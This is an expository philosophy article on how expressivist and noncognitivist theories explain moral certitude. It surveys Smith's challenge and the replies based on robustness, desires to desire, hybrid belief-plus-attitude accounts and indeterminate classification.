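# Moral uncertainty in expressivism and noncognitivism

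## Why degrees of moral confidence are a problem for noncognitivism

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are, as opposed to which of them are correct. Cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a belief. Someone who judges that stealing is wrong has a belief about stealing, much as someone who judges that the road is icy has a belief about the road. Noncognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval, a preference or a plan. On their view, to judge stealing wrong is to be against stealing, not to represent it as having the property of being wrong.

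People are more or less sure of their moral judgements. A person can be certain that torture is wrong, fairly confident that eating meat is wrong, and quite unsure whether white lies are wrong. Cognitivists can easily describe this, because they take moral judgements to be beliefs, and people hold beliefs with more or less confidence. Noncognitivists need a different description, and since 2002 a small literature has developed on whether they can find one.

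### Why anyone is a noncognitivist

One reason for accepting noncognitivism is the link between moral judgement and motivation. Someone who comes to think that she ought to give to charity normally feels some pull towards giving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* traces the point to C. L. Stevenson, an early noncognitivist, who called it the "magnetism" of ethical claims. Some philosophers hold that the link is necessary. *Moralisk övertygelsegrad och kognitivismens eventuella överlägsenhet* (Björkholm 2018) describes their position as the claim that nobody can make a moral judgement without having at least some motivation to act on it. If the judgement is a desire, the link needs no further explanation. Beliefs, however, do not seem to motivate people on their own. The belief that the road is icy does not lead anyone to walk carefully unless they want to avoid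 falling. Cognitivists therefore have to deny that the link is necessary, or explain how a belief about right and wrong can motivate people by itself when other beliefs cannot.

Noncognitivism in this sense is a claim about psychology. Most noncognitivists now combine it with expressivism, the claim about language that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude speakers use it to express. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. If "torture is wrong" meant "I disapprove of torture", two people who argued about torture would each be describing their own minds, and both could be right. Expressivists say that the speaker voices her disapproval rather than describing it, and so really disagrees with someone who approves of torture.

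A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that calling an action wrong makes no factual statement. Later noncognitivists are more conciliatory towards ordinary moral talk. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, describes Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realist" programme, which aims to keep the realist-sounding parts of moral talk (moral truth, moral belief, moral knowledge) and justify them from a noncognitivist starting point. Ordinary moral talk also includes degrees of confidence. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, gives the example of a man who is confident that lying is wrong and even more confident that murder is wrong. A quasi-realist who cannot say what state of mind this man is in has failed in her own aim of accounting for ordinary moral talk.

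### Credence, and two sources of moral doubt

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 that it will rain is certain of rain, and someone with credence 0 is certain that it will stay dry. The usual assumption is that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. In words:

- No credence is lower than 0.
- Whatever is bound to be true, for instance that it will either rain or not rain, has credence 1.
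- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other of them is true is the sum of the credences in each.

A person with credence 0.9 in rain must have credence 0.1 in no rain. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) apply the same scale to moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty*, and add that the numbers need not be exact. Cognitivists can easily do this. Noncognitivists cannot begin by calling moral confidence a degree of belief, so both sides need a neutral word, "certitude", for how sure someone is of a judgement.

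Not all moral doubt is a problem for noncognitivists. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Suppose first that Alice is certain she must give the money if the nets work, and doubts only whether they work. Her doubt is then empirical. A noncognitivist can say that Alice strongly favours giving whenever it protects children, and that she has an ordinary, middling credence that this gift would do so.

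Now suppose that Alice knows every relevant fact about the nets but is still unsure whether she has to give, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is fundamental moral uncertainty, which would remain even if she knew every non-moral fact. Since she has no doubts about the nets, the noncognitivist has to explain her uncertainty by some feature of the attitude itself.

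### The argument of 2002

Michael Smith turned this into a general argument against noncognitivism. In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, a reprint of the 2002 paper), he calls evaluative judgement "Janus-faced" because it resembles both belief and desire. Like beliefs, evaluative judgements can be held with more or less confidence and more or less justification. Like desires, they can lead a rational person to act without any additional desire. Cognitivists can easily explain the resemblance to belief but have difficulty explaining the resemblance to desire. Noncognitivists have the opposite difficulty, and Smith thinks there is one aspect of the resemblance to belief that they cannot explain.

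In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that moral judgements vary in three respects.

Moral judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness. Certitude is how confident someone is in a judgement. Most people are more confident that it would be right to save a drowning child than that they ought to give most of their wealth to charities overseas. Importance is how good, bad, right or wrong someone judges a thing to be. A person may be equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, yet think torture far worse. Robustness is how stable a judgement is under new information and reflection, so it describes the judgement over time rather than at a single moment. Smith defined robustness as the stability of certitude, but Makins notes that importance can also shift. For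 example, someone who reads about the successes of non-violent protest may come to think that political activism matters more than she had supposed.

The second premise is that desires vary only in strength and stability. Stability clearly corresponds to robustness, so strength would have to correspond to both certitude and importance. It could correspond to either one but not to both, because someone can be sure that one act is slightly wrong and unsure whether another is seriously wrong. The conclusion is that moral judgements are not desires.

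Strength of desire alone cannot capture both how confident someone is that an act is wrong and how wrong they take it to be. For example, Ann might have certitude 0.9 that eating eggs is a wrong of size 2, while Ben has certitude 0.18 that it is a wrong of size 10. Both give the rest of their certitude to its not being wrong at all. If they weigh the size of the wrong by how likely they take it to be, Ann arrives at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Ben at 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, so they are equally reluctant to eat eggs. A noncognitivist who has only the strength of a desire to work with would therefore have to assign them the same attitude.

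Suppose the strength of a desire not to eat eggs is how sure someone is that eating them is wrong, multiplied by how wrong they think it would be. Ann is 0.9 sure that it is wrong and rates the wrong at 2, while Ben is 0.18 sure and rates it at 10. Both desires have strength 1.8, but Ann thinks that eating eggs is almost certainly a minor fault, and Ben thinks that it is probably fine but serious if wrong. If a friend convinces both of them that eating eggs is definitely wrong, without changing their views of how wrong it would be, Ann's figure rises from 1.8 to 2 and Ben's from 1.8 to 10. The number 1.8 alone cannot predict this difference. Letting strength stand for only one of the two factors does not help either. If it stands for certitude, the desires have strengths 0.9 and 0.18, which leave out how serious the wrong would be. If it stands for importance, the strengths are 2 and 10,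 which leave out how sure Ann and Ben are. Sepielli (2012), who thinks that noncognitivists can escape the dilemma, states it in much the same way. He says that degrees of a noncognitive state can stand for degrees of judgement or for the strength of the reasons judged, but not for both.

Cognitivists can explain the two numbers separately. On their view, Ann believes that eating eggs is a wrong of size 2. The 2 is part of what she believes, and the 0.9 measures how strongly she believes it.

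The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström raised this difficulty before Smith, in his 1990 textbook *Grundbok i värdeteori*. His target was emotivism, the early form of noncognitivism on which moral judgements are likings and dislikings. As Danielsson reports the argument in *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka* (2009), a liking seems able to vary only in strength, and for an emotivist its strength already reflects how valuable the person takes the thing to be, so nothing is left to reflect how convinced she is that it has that value. Bergström granted that doubts about empirical facts are no special problem for emotivists. The problem arises when someone is unsure which criteria are right, for instance whether consequences determine whether an act is right.

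The first premise is hard to give up. A noncognitivist could reject it by arguing that moral judgements are desires, that desires have no separate dimension of certitude, and that nobody is therefore ever morally unsure in the way people suppose. MacAskill and colleagues call this conclusion incredible, and observe that leading noncognitivists agree that fundamental moral uncertainty exists and needs explaining. The reply would also be self-defeating for a quasi-realist.

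The second premise is weaker, because it lists the useful features of desires and the list could be incomplete. Smith, whom Ridge quotes, cautiously says that desires have just two structural features "that look like they will be of any use" here. Makins rejects the premise outright and proposes ambivalence as a third feature. Ridge also finds an unstated assumption that noncognitivists may appeal only to features of desires. The argument is therefore best read as a demand that noncognitivists explain where the second number comes from.

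Replacing desires with another practical attitude does not obviously help. Allan Gibbard identifies the judgement about what one ought to do, all things considered, with a plan to do it. Desires at least vary in strength, but as MacAskill and colleagues say, it is doubtful that plans come in degrees at all. If they don't, a planning theory starts with even less structure than Smith allowed.

### Certitude as robustness

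The simplest repair uses only the strength and stability of desires. It treats a desire's strength as the importance of the moral judgment and its stability as the person's confidence in that judgment. On this account, Ann is very sure that eating eggs is wrong if it would take a lot to change her mind.

This has some plausibility, because when a person drops an opinion at the first mild objection, others tend to conclude that she was never very sure of it. Danielsson takes this as a sign that people sometimes mean stability when they talk about conviction. The repair would be circular on Smith's definition, which makes robustness the stability of certitude. Danielsson avoids the circularity with a notion of "firmness", which is how much argument or information it would have taken to make someone abandon her current judgement. Likes and dislikes can be firm in this sense, just as beliefs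 can.

Someone can be sure of a moral judgement but easily talked out of it, or unsure of it but hard to shift. Bykvist and Olson (2010), in *Om moraliska övertygelsers styrka och emotivismens svaghet*, contrast moral weathervanes with moral dogmatists. The weathervane is quite certain that euthanasia is wrong and defends this view heatedly, but very little argument would change his mind. The dogmatist is not at all sure that euthanasia is wrong, but hardly anything would make him give up his tentative opinion. If certitude were the same as firmness, neither man could exist. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case similar to the weathervane, a woman who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has been reading. They also describe someone who begins, on little evidence, with a very low credence that insects have moral rights, and whose credence stays just as low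 as she gets more information. Her judgement that insects have no rights has become more robust, but she is no more certain of it.

Danielsson considers a variant in which a person's certitude is her belief about how firm her judgement is. The weathervane is a counterexample to this too, since he may be well aware that he will probably have changed his mind by Friday and still be certain today that euthanasia is wrong. Giving up a judgement quickly is evidence, often good evidence, that someone was unsure of it, but it is not the same thing as being unsure.

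### Certitude as a desire to desire

A more ambitious repair adds structure by treating the judgment that an act is right as a desire to desire it. On this proposal, when Mary judges that she ought to keep her promises, the strength of her desire to keep them represents how important she judges this to be, and the strength of her desire to have that desire represents her certitude. The two strengths can vary independently, so the proposal can distinguish importance from certitude. Smith considered and rejected it.

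One complaint is that it is arbitrary to treat the upper desire as certitude and the lower one as importance, rather than the reverse. According to *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003), Smith saw no reason to prefer either assignment. Danielsson partly answers this by keeping the moral judgement in the first-order liking, where emotivists always put it, and treating certitude as an attitude that the person takes towards that liking. It is not strange to think of being sure as a stance towards one's own opinion, so the order has some rationale, and arbitrariness alone probably does not defeat the proposal.

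Smith's other complaint, as Lenman reports it, is about motivation. Great confidence in a minor matter should sometimes, but not always, outweigh faint confidence in a major one. In the terms of the earlier example, certitude 0.9 in a wrong of size 2 (1.8) outweighs certitude 0.1 in a wrong of size 10 (1.0), but it loses to certitude 0.3 in a wrong of size 10 (3.0). Stacked desires do not work this way. If Mary is moved by her desire to have certain desires, the stronger of two such desires always wins, so certitude would always outweigh importance. The strength of the desires she would like to have makes no difference, because they are only the objects of her desire and do not themselves move her.

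In the most damaging case, which comes from MacAskill and colleagues, an evil demon threatens to harm your family unless you desire always to keep your promises. The demon cares only whether you have the desire, not whether you keep your promises. You would then badly want to have it, but you might still be very unsure whether there is any moral reason to keep every promise. On the proposal, your intense desire to desire would make you highly certain that there is. But the threat only gives you a motive for having the desire, which has no bearing on how sure you are.

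Danielsson tries to exclude such cases by restricting which desires to desire count. For ordinary beliefs, the proposal is that being sure of something is liking to believe it, but not as a means to happiness, safety or any valuable end other than truth. Wanting to believe in God in order to get to heaven therefore does not make someone surer that God exists. Bykvist and Olson reply that the restriction does not carry over to morality if emotivists are right. A person can value a belief for being true because beliefs represent the world, but a liking represents nothing, so it is hard to see what valuing a liking as a way to the truth would amount to. They also consider a fix, which they credit to Jens Johansson, in which the goal is to like what is good. This fix needs the sentence "if X is good, then I like X", which puts "good" inside a conditional, where noncognitivists already struggle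 to say what moral words mean (the Frege–Geach problem).

Bykvist and Olson add that small children can be more or less sure that something is wrong, although they may have no attitudes towards their own attitudes. This objection is partly empirical and carries less weight than the demon example, but it suggests that moral doubt requires less sophistication than the proposal implies.

### What an adequate account has to do

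Critics have judged more elaborate accounts than these by a fairly stable set of tests. Many of the tests come from *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson 2012), which criticizes one such account.

Certitude has to come in degrees, on a scale with two ends. A person can be fully certain that torture is wrong, and nothing could make her more certain. Desire seems to have no such maximum. Complete indifference might serve as the bottom of the scale, but however much someone wants a thing, as Bykvist and Olson put it, we can imagine her wanting it more. They call this the normalisation problem. It matters because a figure such as 0.9 is a fraction of full certainty, and it means nothing until we have said what full certainty is. Beddor doubts for this kind of reason that talk of a 0.8 degree of disapproval makes sense.

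An account must also let certitude vary independently of importance, so that it can distinguish Ann from Ben, and independently of robustness, so that it can allow for the weathervane.

People compare their moral certainty with their certainty about facts, so noncognitivism has to allow for such comparisons. Most people are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the utilitarian claim that the right actions are exactly those that maximise happiness. Björkholm is very sure that giving to charity is right and only moderately sure that it will rain at midsummer. If certitude is a degree of belief about facts but a degree of desire about morals, comparing the two requires a common scale. Measuring both from 0 to 1 would not supply one, just as a humidity of 0.7 is not more than an exam mark of 0.6 in any useful sense. Cognitivists avoid this problem because they treat both kinds of certitude as degrees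 of belief. Björkholm concedes that they have no agreed theory of what a degree of belief is, but they can apply whichever theory is correct to both rain and charity.

A noncognitivist account must also explain fundamental moral uncertainty. Alice may know all about the nets and still wonder what she owes to strangers. If an account explains only her doubts about whether the nets work, it covers just the cases that Bergström already conceded in 1990.

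Finally, certitude should not rise or fall merely because a person's mood changes or someone rewards her for having an attitude. Bykvist and Olson describe a person who becomes listless and no longer feels much in favour of charity work or anything else. If certitude were the strength of a motivating attitude, she would automatically have become less sure that charity work is right. Yet listlessness does not make anyone less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. Her interest in being moral has certainly faded, and she may also have lost moral confidence, but her condition does not imply that she has. The case of a demon who rewards her for having an attitude raises a more general difficulty. Philosophers call a reason the "wrong kind" when it makes an attitude worth having without showing that the attitude's object deserves it. Bykvist and Olson point out that no way of separating the wrong kind of reason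 from the right kind is generally accepted. Cognitivists do not need one to explain certitude, because they do not explain it as an attitude that a person favours having.

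## Accounts that add a belief to the moral attitude

Smith's argument works only if noncognitivists must explain moral judgements in terms of desires alone, and the first replies to him dropped that restriction. On these views, every moral judgement combines a desire-like attitude with an ordinary belief about non-moral facts. The strength of the belief can then represent certitude, and the strength of the desire can represent importance. Philosophers call such views hybrid, or ecumenical, expressivism. The basic idea is older than Smith's challenge. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, R. M. Hare had already held that moral judgements primarily prescribe and secondarily describe.

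Danielsson assumed that extra beliefs were unlikely to help the emotivist. Bykvist and Olson disagree, although they are the main critics of the hybrid accounts. They say that if treating moral judgements as attitudes causes the emotivist's problems, it is not unreasonable to think that adding a belief might solve them.

### The simple version

Clara is a utilitarian, and she judges that it is right to keep to a vegetarian diet. On the simplest hybrid account, her judgement has two parts:

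- a general approval of actions in so far as they tend to maximise overall happiness
- a belief that keeping to a vegetarian diet tends to do this

Which property this is depends on the speaker's moral views. Someone else might approve of actions insofar as they kill no animals, and believe that the diet has that property. In each case, the speaker's certitude is the degree of her belief, and the importance she attaches to the diet is the strength of her approval.

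On these accounts, Ann and Ben can be equally reluctant to eat eggs but have different states of mind. Suppose Ann disapproves weakly (2) of whatever harms animals and has credence 0.9 that egg farming harms hens, while Ben disapproves strongly (10) but has credence 0.18. Multiplying disapproval by credence gives each a reluctance of 1.8. If a friend convinces both of them that egg farming harms hens, their credences rise to 1 and their disapproval stays the same, so Ann's reluctance rises to 2 and Ben's to 10, as it should.

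This account also doesn't require anyone to say what a maximal desire would be, because full certainty is credence 1 in the relevant belief. Clara can compare her certitude about the diet with her certitude about tomorrow's rain, since both are degrees of ordinary belief. MacAskill and colleagues add that the account leaves room for some failures of motivation. A listless person may have a general desire to get some work done today without desiring to do any particular piece of work. Similarly, Clara may approve of whatever maximises happiness without having any desire to cook lentils.

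Adding a belief can seem to concede cognitivism. If Clara's judgement contains the belief that the diet maximises happiness, a cognitivist could say that this belief is her moral judgement, and that the judgement is true if the belief is. Ridge gave two replies in 2003. First, cognitivists think that everyone who makes a given moral judgement must have a belief with a particular kind of content, whereas on the hybrid view the content varies with what the speaker approves of. Second, the truth of the belief does not settle whether the moral sentence is true. A critic of utilitarianism can agree that the diet maximises happiness and still deny that it is right, and in denying this he expresses his own attitudes. Ridge relies here on a minimalist theory of truth, on which calling a moral claim true does little more than repeat it.

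This is a good reply to Smith, but it covers only part of moral doubt. Suppose Clara studies farming and nutrition until she is certain that a vegetarian diet maximises happiness. She then reads a critic of utilitarianism and begins to doubt whether maximising happiness is what makes actions right. She is now less sure that the diet is right, but she is still certain that it maximises happiness, so on the simple version her certitude is still 1. Björkholm's general objection is that the account explains how sure someone is that an action has a certain property, but not how sure she is that the property matters morally.

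The hybrid theorist cannot use the strength of Clara's approval to represent this further doubt, because that strength already represents importance. If it represented both, a weak approval of maximising happiness could mean either that Clara is sure it matters a little or that she is unsure whether it matters a great deal. This is Smith's original problem again, applied to the general standard instead of the particular act.

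### What an improved self would want

Lenman's reply to Smith starts from a familiar noncognitivist account of moral doubt, which Blackburn also gives. On this account, when Clara wonders whether a vegetarian diet is right, she is wondering what attitude she would take to it if she were improved in various ways, for instance if she knew all the facts and were much cleverer. She does not know for certain what this improved Clara would want, so she can be more or less confident about it.

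On the account Lenman builds from this, Clara's judgement combines a desire to act as her improved self would want with a belief that her improved self would want her to be a vegetarian. Certitude is her confidence in that belief, and importance is how strongly she thinks her improved self would want her to be a vegetarian. The improvements have to be specified in purely descriptive terms, such as "knows all the facts", because otherwise the belief would be a moral belief, and noncognitivists do not think there are moral beliefs. When Clara calls these changes improvements, she expresses her attitude towards them.

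Lenman's account handles importance better than the simple version does, because Clara's improved self can want some things more than others. In the simple version, she had one general approval with one strength, so every act that maximised happiness would have mattered equally unless the approval varied with the amount of happiness at stake. Lenman in effect copies the cognitivist's arrangement, in which the size of the wrong is part of what someone believes and certitude is how strongly she believes it.

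Clara's actual desires, by contrast, reflect how much she cares about acting on her moral judgements. She may be sure that her improved self would strongly want her to give up meat, yet care less about this than about the taste of bacon. Lenman regards this as ordinary weakness of will, which critics sometimes say noncognitivists cannot explain. A bout of listlessness can also weaken these desires without making her any less sure of her judgements.

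Ridge proposed nearly the same account in 2003, and took its main idea, an idealized advisor, from Smith. In Smith's cognitivist theory, judging an act desirable is believing that one would advise oneself to do it if one were fully informed and had coherent desires. Ridge keeps the advisor but does not accept that all speakers must have the same one in mind. Some people would insist that an ideal advisor must be altruistic, and would worry that knowing every fact might make a person jaded. He also cites Richard Holton's example of the Muggletonians, a religious sect who took the story of the tree of knowledge very seriously and thought reason and knowledge harmful. They would have seen their fully informed selves as something like Satan, yet it is hard to believe that they did not understand the word "good". So in Ridge's account each speaker's approvals determine which advisor she has in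 mind.

Both accounts also get motivation right, unlike the account of certitude as a desire to desire. Suppose Clara's grandmother has cooked a roast. Clara is 0.95 sure that her improved self would want her, with strength 2, to eat it and spare her grandmother's feelings. She is 0.5 sure that her improved self would want her, with strength 6, to refuse meat. If she wants to act as her improved self would want, it makes sense for her to weigh eating at 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and refusing at 0.5 × 6 = 3, and so to refuse. If she were only 0.2 sure of the reason to refuse, its weight would be 1.2 and she would eat, so neither certitude nor importance always decides what she does.

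Lenman shows that the same device can repair the desire-to-desire account. Suppose Clara's judgement is a desire to desire a vegetarian diet, which she holds because she believes her improved self would want her to have that desire. Her certitude is again her confidence about the improved self, so Smith's complaint that the two levels of desire could just as well swap roles no longer applies. The repaired account also separates two kinds of importance. Lenman's example, which echoes Aristotle, is bodily pleasure. An improved self might strongly want one to desire such pleasures moderately. They are then important in one way, because a person who did not want them at all would be missing something, but fairly unimportant in another, because one should not want them very much.

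Lenman offered this account only to refute Smith's claim that no noncognitivist account could work, and joked that he lacked the metaethical certitude to say it was true. But MacAskill and colleagues think it fails for the same reason as the simple version. Suppose Clara becomes certain that a fully informed and very clever version of herself would want her to be a vegetarian. On Lenman's account, she should then be certain that being a vegetarian is right. Yet she can still wonder whether whatever such a person wants is right. Perhaps so much knowledge would make that person cold, or cleverness would lead her to explain away feelings she ought to trust.

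A better description of the improved self would not help Lenman, because whatever non-moral description he chooses, someone can be sure what a person who fits it would approve of but unsure whether that is right. Ridge's argument about the Muggletonians supports this objection, although he used it to defend the advisor view. If competent speakers can disagree about which advisor to trust, a single speaker can presumably be unsure which to trust.

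Lenman did consider doubt about the standard itself. He suggests that Clara's confidence in her fully informed self may be partly confidence that this self would also want her to follow its advice, and partly confidence that its advice would agree with that of other selves she respects. A religious believer, for example, might respect both a fully informed version of himself and one who conforms completely to God's will, but be unsure whether the two would agree. A few people may have a single standard that overrides the rest. Lenman thinks even they can fall short of certainty, because someone who came to meet that standard might decide it was overrated.

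MacAskill and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that Lenman has no way to explain doubt about the standard. But his explanation still relies on beliefs about what hypothetical people would want. Suppose an advisor is cold, consistent and entirely pleased with himself. Clara can be certain that he would endorse his own advice, and even that every other advisor she has considered would agree with him, without being certain that he is right. His approval of himself may be some evidence in his favour, but her confidence in him cannot consist in believing that he approves of himself.

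In 2003 Ridge responded differently. He granted that his account did not cover a speaker's confidence in her whole conception of the good, but doubted that there was much to explain. Ordinary people understand the question "How confident are you that pleasure is good for its own sake?", and he could explain their answers as beliefs about the advisor. He was less sure that they understand questions such as how confident they are in their concept of goodness as what God would command. A quasi-realist has to make sense only of what common sense clearly recognises, so on this view the remaining problem was small, if it was a problem at all.

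People can doubt their moral standards without asking a question as strange as Ridge's. A believer may lose confidence that God's commands settle what is right, and a utilitarian may wonder whether happiness is all that counts. Neither has to talk about their concepts. The problem is also far-reaching, because Clara applies her standard to everything she judges. If she begins to doubt it, she has some reason to doubt every moral conclusion she has used it to reach.

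Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, raises two further objections to accounts like Lenman's and Blackburn's. He says that a person's view of how well her judgement would survive improvement is one thing we may mean by "confidence", but not what philosophers mean by credence, which is closer to her willingness to rely on the judgement when something she values is at stake. He also thinks the accounts demand too much reflection, because people who never think about improved versions of themselves are still surer of some moral judgements than of others. The second objection seems to apply to his own 2003 account too, which requires everyone who makes a moral judgement to have beliefs about an advisor.

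### Adding the strength of the desire

By 2007 Ridge had accepted that an adequate account needs something more than belief about the advisor. The definition in Ridge (2007), in *Ecumenical Expressivism*, which MacAskill and colleagues quote, has two factors. Clara's certitude that a vegetarian diet is right depends on

- how certain she is, in the ordinary sense, that the relevant sort of advisor would approve of it
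- how strong her desire to do what such an advisor would approve of is, relative to her other desires

The second factor covers the doubts that Lenman's account leaves out. When Clara loses faith in her advisor, her belief about what he would approve of can stay the same, but her desire to follow him weakens, and her certitude falls.

Ridge does not say how to combine the two factors. If we multiply them, Clara's certitude stays between 0 and 1 only if the second factor does, and desires have no evident maximum. Adding ordinary belief to the account therefore does not solve the normalisation problem, because the measure still includes the strength of a desire. MacAskill and colleagues add that this again makes it hard to compare moral certitude with certitude about facts. Ruokonen (2020), in *We are all smug*, doubts this second objection. He thinks that the comparison would be possible,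 whether or not it felt natural, if noncognitivists could put moral certitude on a scale from 0 to 1, and that examples from arithmetic are a poor guide to comparisons with ordinary factual beliefs. Even if Ruokonen is right, Ridge still needs such a scale.

The more serious objection concerns what the second factor measures. In 2009 Bykvist and Olson posed a dilemma for Ridge, which MacAskill and colleagues restate. If certitude depended on the absolute strength of the desire, then depression, which weakens desires generally, would make people less sure of all their moral judgements. Ridge therefore had good reason to choose relative strength, which stays the same if depression weakens all of Clara's desires in the same proportion. But relative strength also changes when her other desires change, because the natural way to define it is as the strength of one desire divided by a weighted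 average of the strengths of all the others.

| Clara's situation | Desire to follow her advisor | Average of her other desires | Relative strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary week | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| She falls in love | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| She becomes depressed | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Clara falls in love with an old friend, and her desires concerning him grow much stronger. Her desire to do as her advisor would approve stays at 6, but its relative strength halves, so she becomes less sure that a vegetarian diet is right, and less sure of every other moral judgement she makes. MacAskill and colleagues allow that love may sometimes lead a person to doubt morality, but it need not. On Ridge's definition, it would do so whenever the moral desire did not grow in proportion. A sudden craving for ice cream would have a smaller effect in the same direction. If Clara fell out of love or lost the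 craving, she would become more confident that the diet is right.

If certitude depends on the absolute strength of the desire to follow the advisor, the romance makes no difference, because that desire is 6 before and after. But when Clara is depressed, the desire drops to 3 and her certitude drops with it, which is the result Ridge wanted to avoid.

In the ordinary week, the ratio can also produce a certitude above 1, which is full certainty. If Clara is 0.8 certain that the advisor would approve of the diet, multiplying by the relative strength of 1.5 gives 1.2. Ridge could use a share instead, dividing the strength of this desire by the total strength of all Clara's desires, including this one. A share cannot exceed 1, but it equals 1 only if she wants nothing except to follow her advisor. People can be completely certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong while also wanting other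 things.

A defender of Ridge might narrow the comparison further, measuring the desire only against Clara's attraction to rival advisors. Love and ice cream would then no longer count, and a depression that weakened all these attractions equally would not change the result. If she were drawn three times as strongly to a utilitarian advisor as to the only other one she took seriously, the utilitarian would have a share of 0.75, which at least looks like a degree of certitude.

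But a case that Ridge raised against his own view in 2018 would still be a problem. He imagines meeting the ideal advisor and finding his appearance so magnificent that the desire to follow his advice becomes far stronger. On the motivational theory, Ridge would then become more confident in all his moral judgements, including the judgement that knowledge is good for its own sake. He calls this absurd, since how attractive an advisor is has no bearing on whether his advice is right. The problem arises whether confidence is measured by relative strength, absolute strength or a share among advisors, because the desire to follow this advisor grows while everything else stays the same. To exclude the case, Ridge would have to separate desires that reflect moral confidence from desires with some other source, without relying on the idea of moral confidence. The desire-to-desire account faced a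 similar task in the demon example.

Ridge gave up the 2007 account. He credits Bykvist and Olson with several powerful objections to it, and says the difficulty of answering them led him to look for another approach. Very roughly, the new approach explains certitude through willingness to bet.

Lenman, one of the first to use the hybrid structure against Smith, has since criticised it. In *An ecumenical matter?*, Lenman (2019) discusses a later version of Ridge's view, in which a moral judgement consists of a "normative perspective" and beliefs about standards that the perspective determines. He argues that building such perspectives into moral judgement raises serious problems, and that the best way to deal with them effectively turns hybrid expressivism back into the pure kind. If he is right, expressivists will find it harder to meet Smith's challenge simply by pointing to the belief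 in the hybrid.

### Doubt about how to classify

In the accounts so far, Clara's moral standard is definite, and her moral uncertainty depends on how sure she is that an act meets it or how attached she is to it. Eriksson and Francén Olinder (2016), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Classification Account of Moral Uncertainty*, explain fundamental moral doubt by the possibility that a person's standard is not definite. They contrast fundamental doubt with "derivative" doubt, which comes only from doubt about the facts.

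Eriksson and Francén Olinder begin with non-moral doubts. A person may know all the relevant facts about a thing and still be unsure what to call it. For example, she may see exactly how much hair Tom has and be undecided about whether he is bald. They argue that similar psychological factors lie behind fundamental moral doubt, and that both kinds of doubt are best understood as uncertainty about classification.

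Ridge explains the idea with cluster concepts, which people grasp through several loosely related criteria rather than a strict definition. Suppose that Clara is no longer a strict utilitarian. She is disposed to class an act as wrong if it causes suffering, ends a life that was going well, betrays a creature that depends on her, or does serious damage for a trivial benefit. She has never fixed how many of these criteria are enough. Factory farming meets nearly all of them, and she calls it wrong without hesitation. Then she considers eating hens that a neighbour has kept in comfort and killed painlessly. This meets some of the criteria but not others, so she is disposed both to class it as wrong and not to. She knows everything about the hens but is still undecided about whether it would be wrong to eat them.

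This account allows moral doubt to remain even with full knowledge of the facts, which the simple version and Lenman's account could not do. Because the doubt does not consist in the strength of a desire, neither romance nor depression directly affects it.

The objection is that hesitating over a borderline case is different from being unsure what the truth is. Ridge borrows the point from Stephen Schiffer, a philosopher of language who distinguishes ordinary partial belief from the partial belief that comes from vagueness. In Schiffer's example, Sally looks at Tom, a borderline case of baldness, and is ambivalent about whether to judge him bald. But "she doesn't take herself to be ignorant of the real state of affairs", and counting his hairs would not help her.

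People in fundamental moral doubt do not usually see their situation in this way. They think further reflection might in principle show them the answer. Ridge notes that people agonise over whether they must give all their money to charity, or whether to tell a friend's spouse about the friend's infidelity, but nobody agonises over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald. Clara lies awake wondering whether it would be wrong to eat the neighbour's hens. If she treated that question as Sally treats the case of Tom, she would see that her standard does not settle it and perhaps shrug.

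One might reply that people do agonise over some borderline cases. A family can agonise, for instance, over whether a patient on a ventilator still counts as alive. But they are surely tormented by doubt about what they ought to do, such as whether they may switch the machine off, and not about which word applies. If a doctor told them that "alive" has no precise boundary, the moral question would be just as painful. The example gives Eriksson and Francén Olinder little help, because the distress comes from the kind of doubt they are trying to explain.

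Schiffer's point is compatible with indeterminate standards playing some part in moral life. Some moral hesitation may well be like Sally's, such as doubt about exactly how late one can be before breaking a promise to arrive "around noon". But this kind of moral doubt is unusually relaxed, and noncognitivists also need to explain the less relaxed kind.

Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, reply that the classification account has the same problem as its predecessors. The problem could return even if Clara's standard is perfectly sharp and she has no doubt that it classes eating the neighbour's hens as permissible. She can still wonder whether eating them is permissible, just as she could wonder whether maximising happiness was what mattered. Her dispositions to classify can be fully determinate while she wonders this.

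Eriksson and Francén Olinder recognise that some cases are like this, and offer a separate "projectivist" account of them. As Ridge summarises it, Clara endorses her standard and is sure how it applies, but she wrongly supposes that her moral judgement is a fully representational belief, one that describes how things are. Such beliefs can be inaccurate, so she forms a second belief, that her judgement might be mistaken. Her uncertainty consists in this second belief. The account should appeal to noncognitivists because it allows moral doubt to feel like doubt about a fact, even though there is no moral fact of the kind she has in mind.

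Bykvist and Olson think the projectivist account has unacceptable implications. Ridge objects that, like Lenman's account, it makes moral doubt implausibly intellectual. On this account, Clara must have a view about what sort of mental state her judgement is before she can be unsure whether to eat a hen. Bykvist and Olson's earlier remark about small children also applies here.

Ridge also complains that the account attributes an error to everyone who doubts in this way. A noncognitivist who thinks that ordinary moral thought is confused could accept that. It is much harder to accept for a quasi-realist, who wants to vindicate ordinary moral talk, because she would have to tell Clara that her doubt about the standard rests on a misunderstanding of her own state of mind. If Clara believed this, it is unclear what would remain of her doubt, but she would presumably still want to know whether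 eating the hens was wrong.

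## Moral confidence as strength of a single practical attitude

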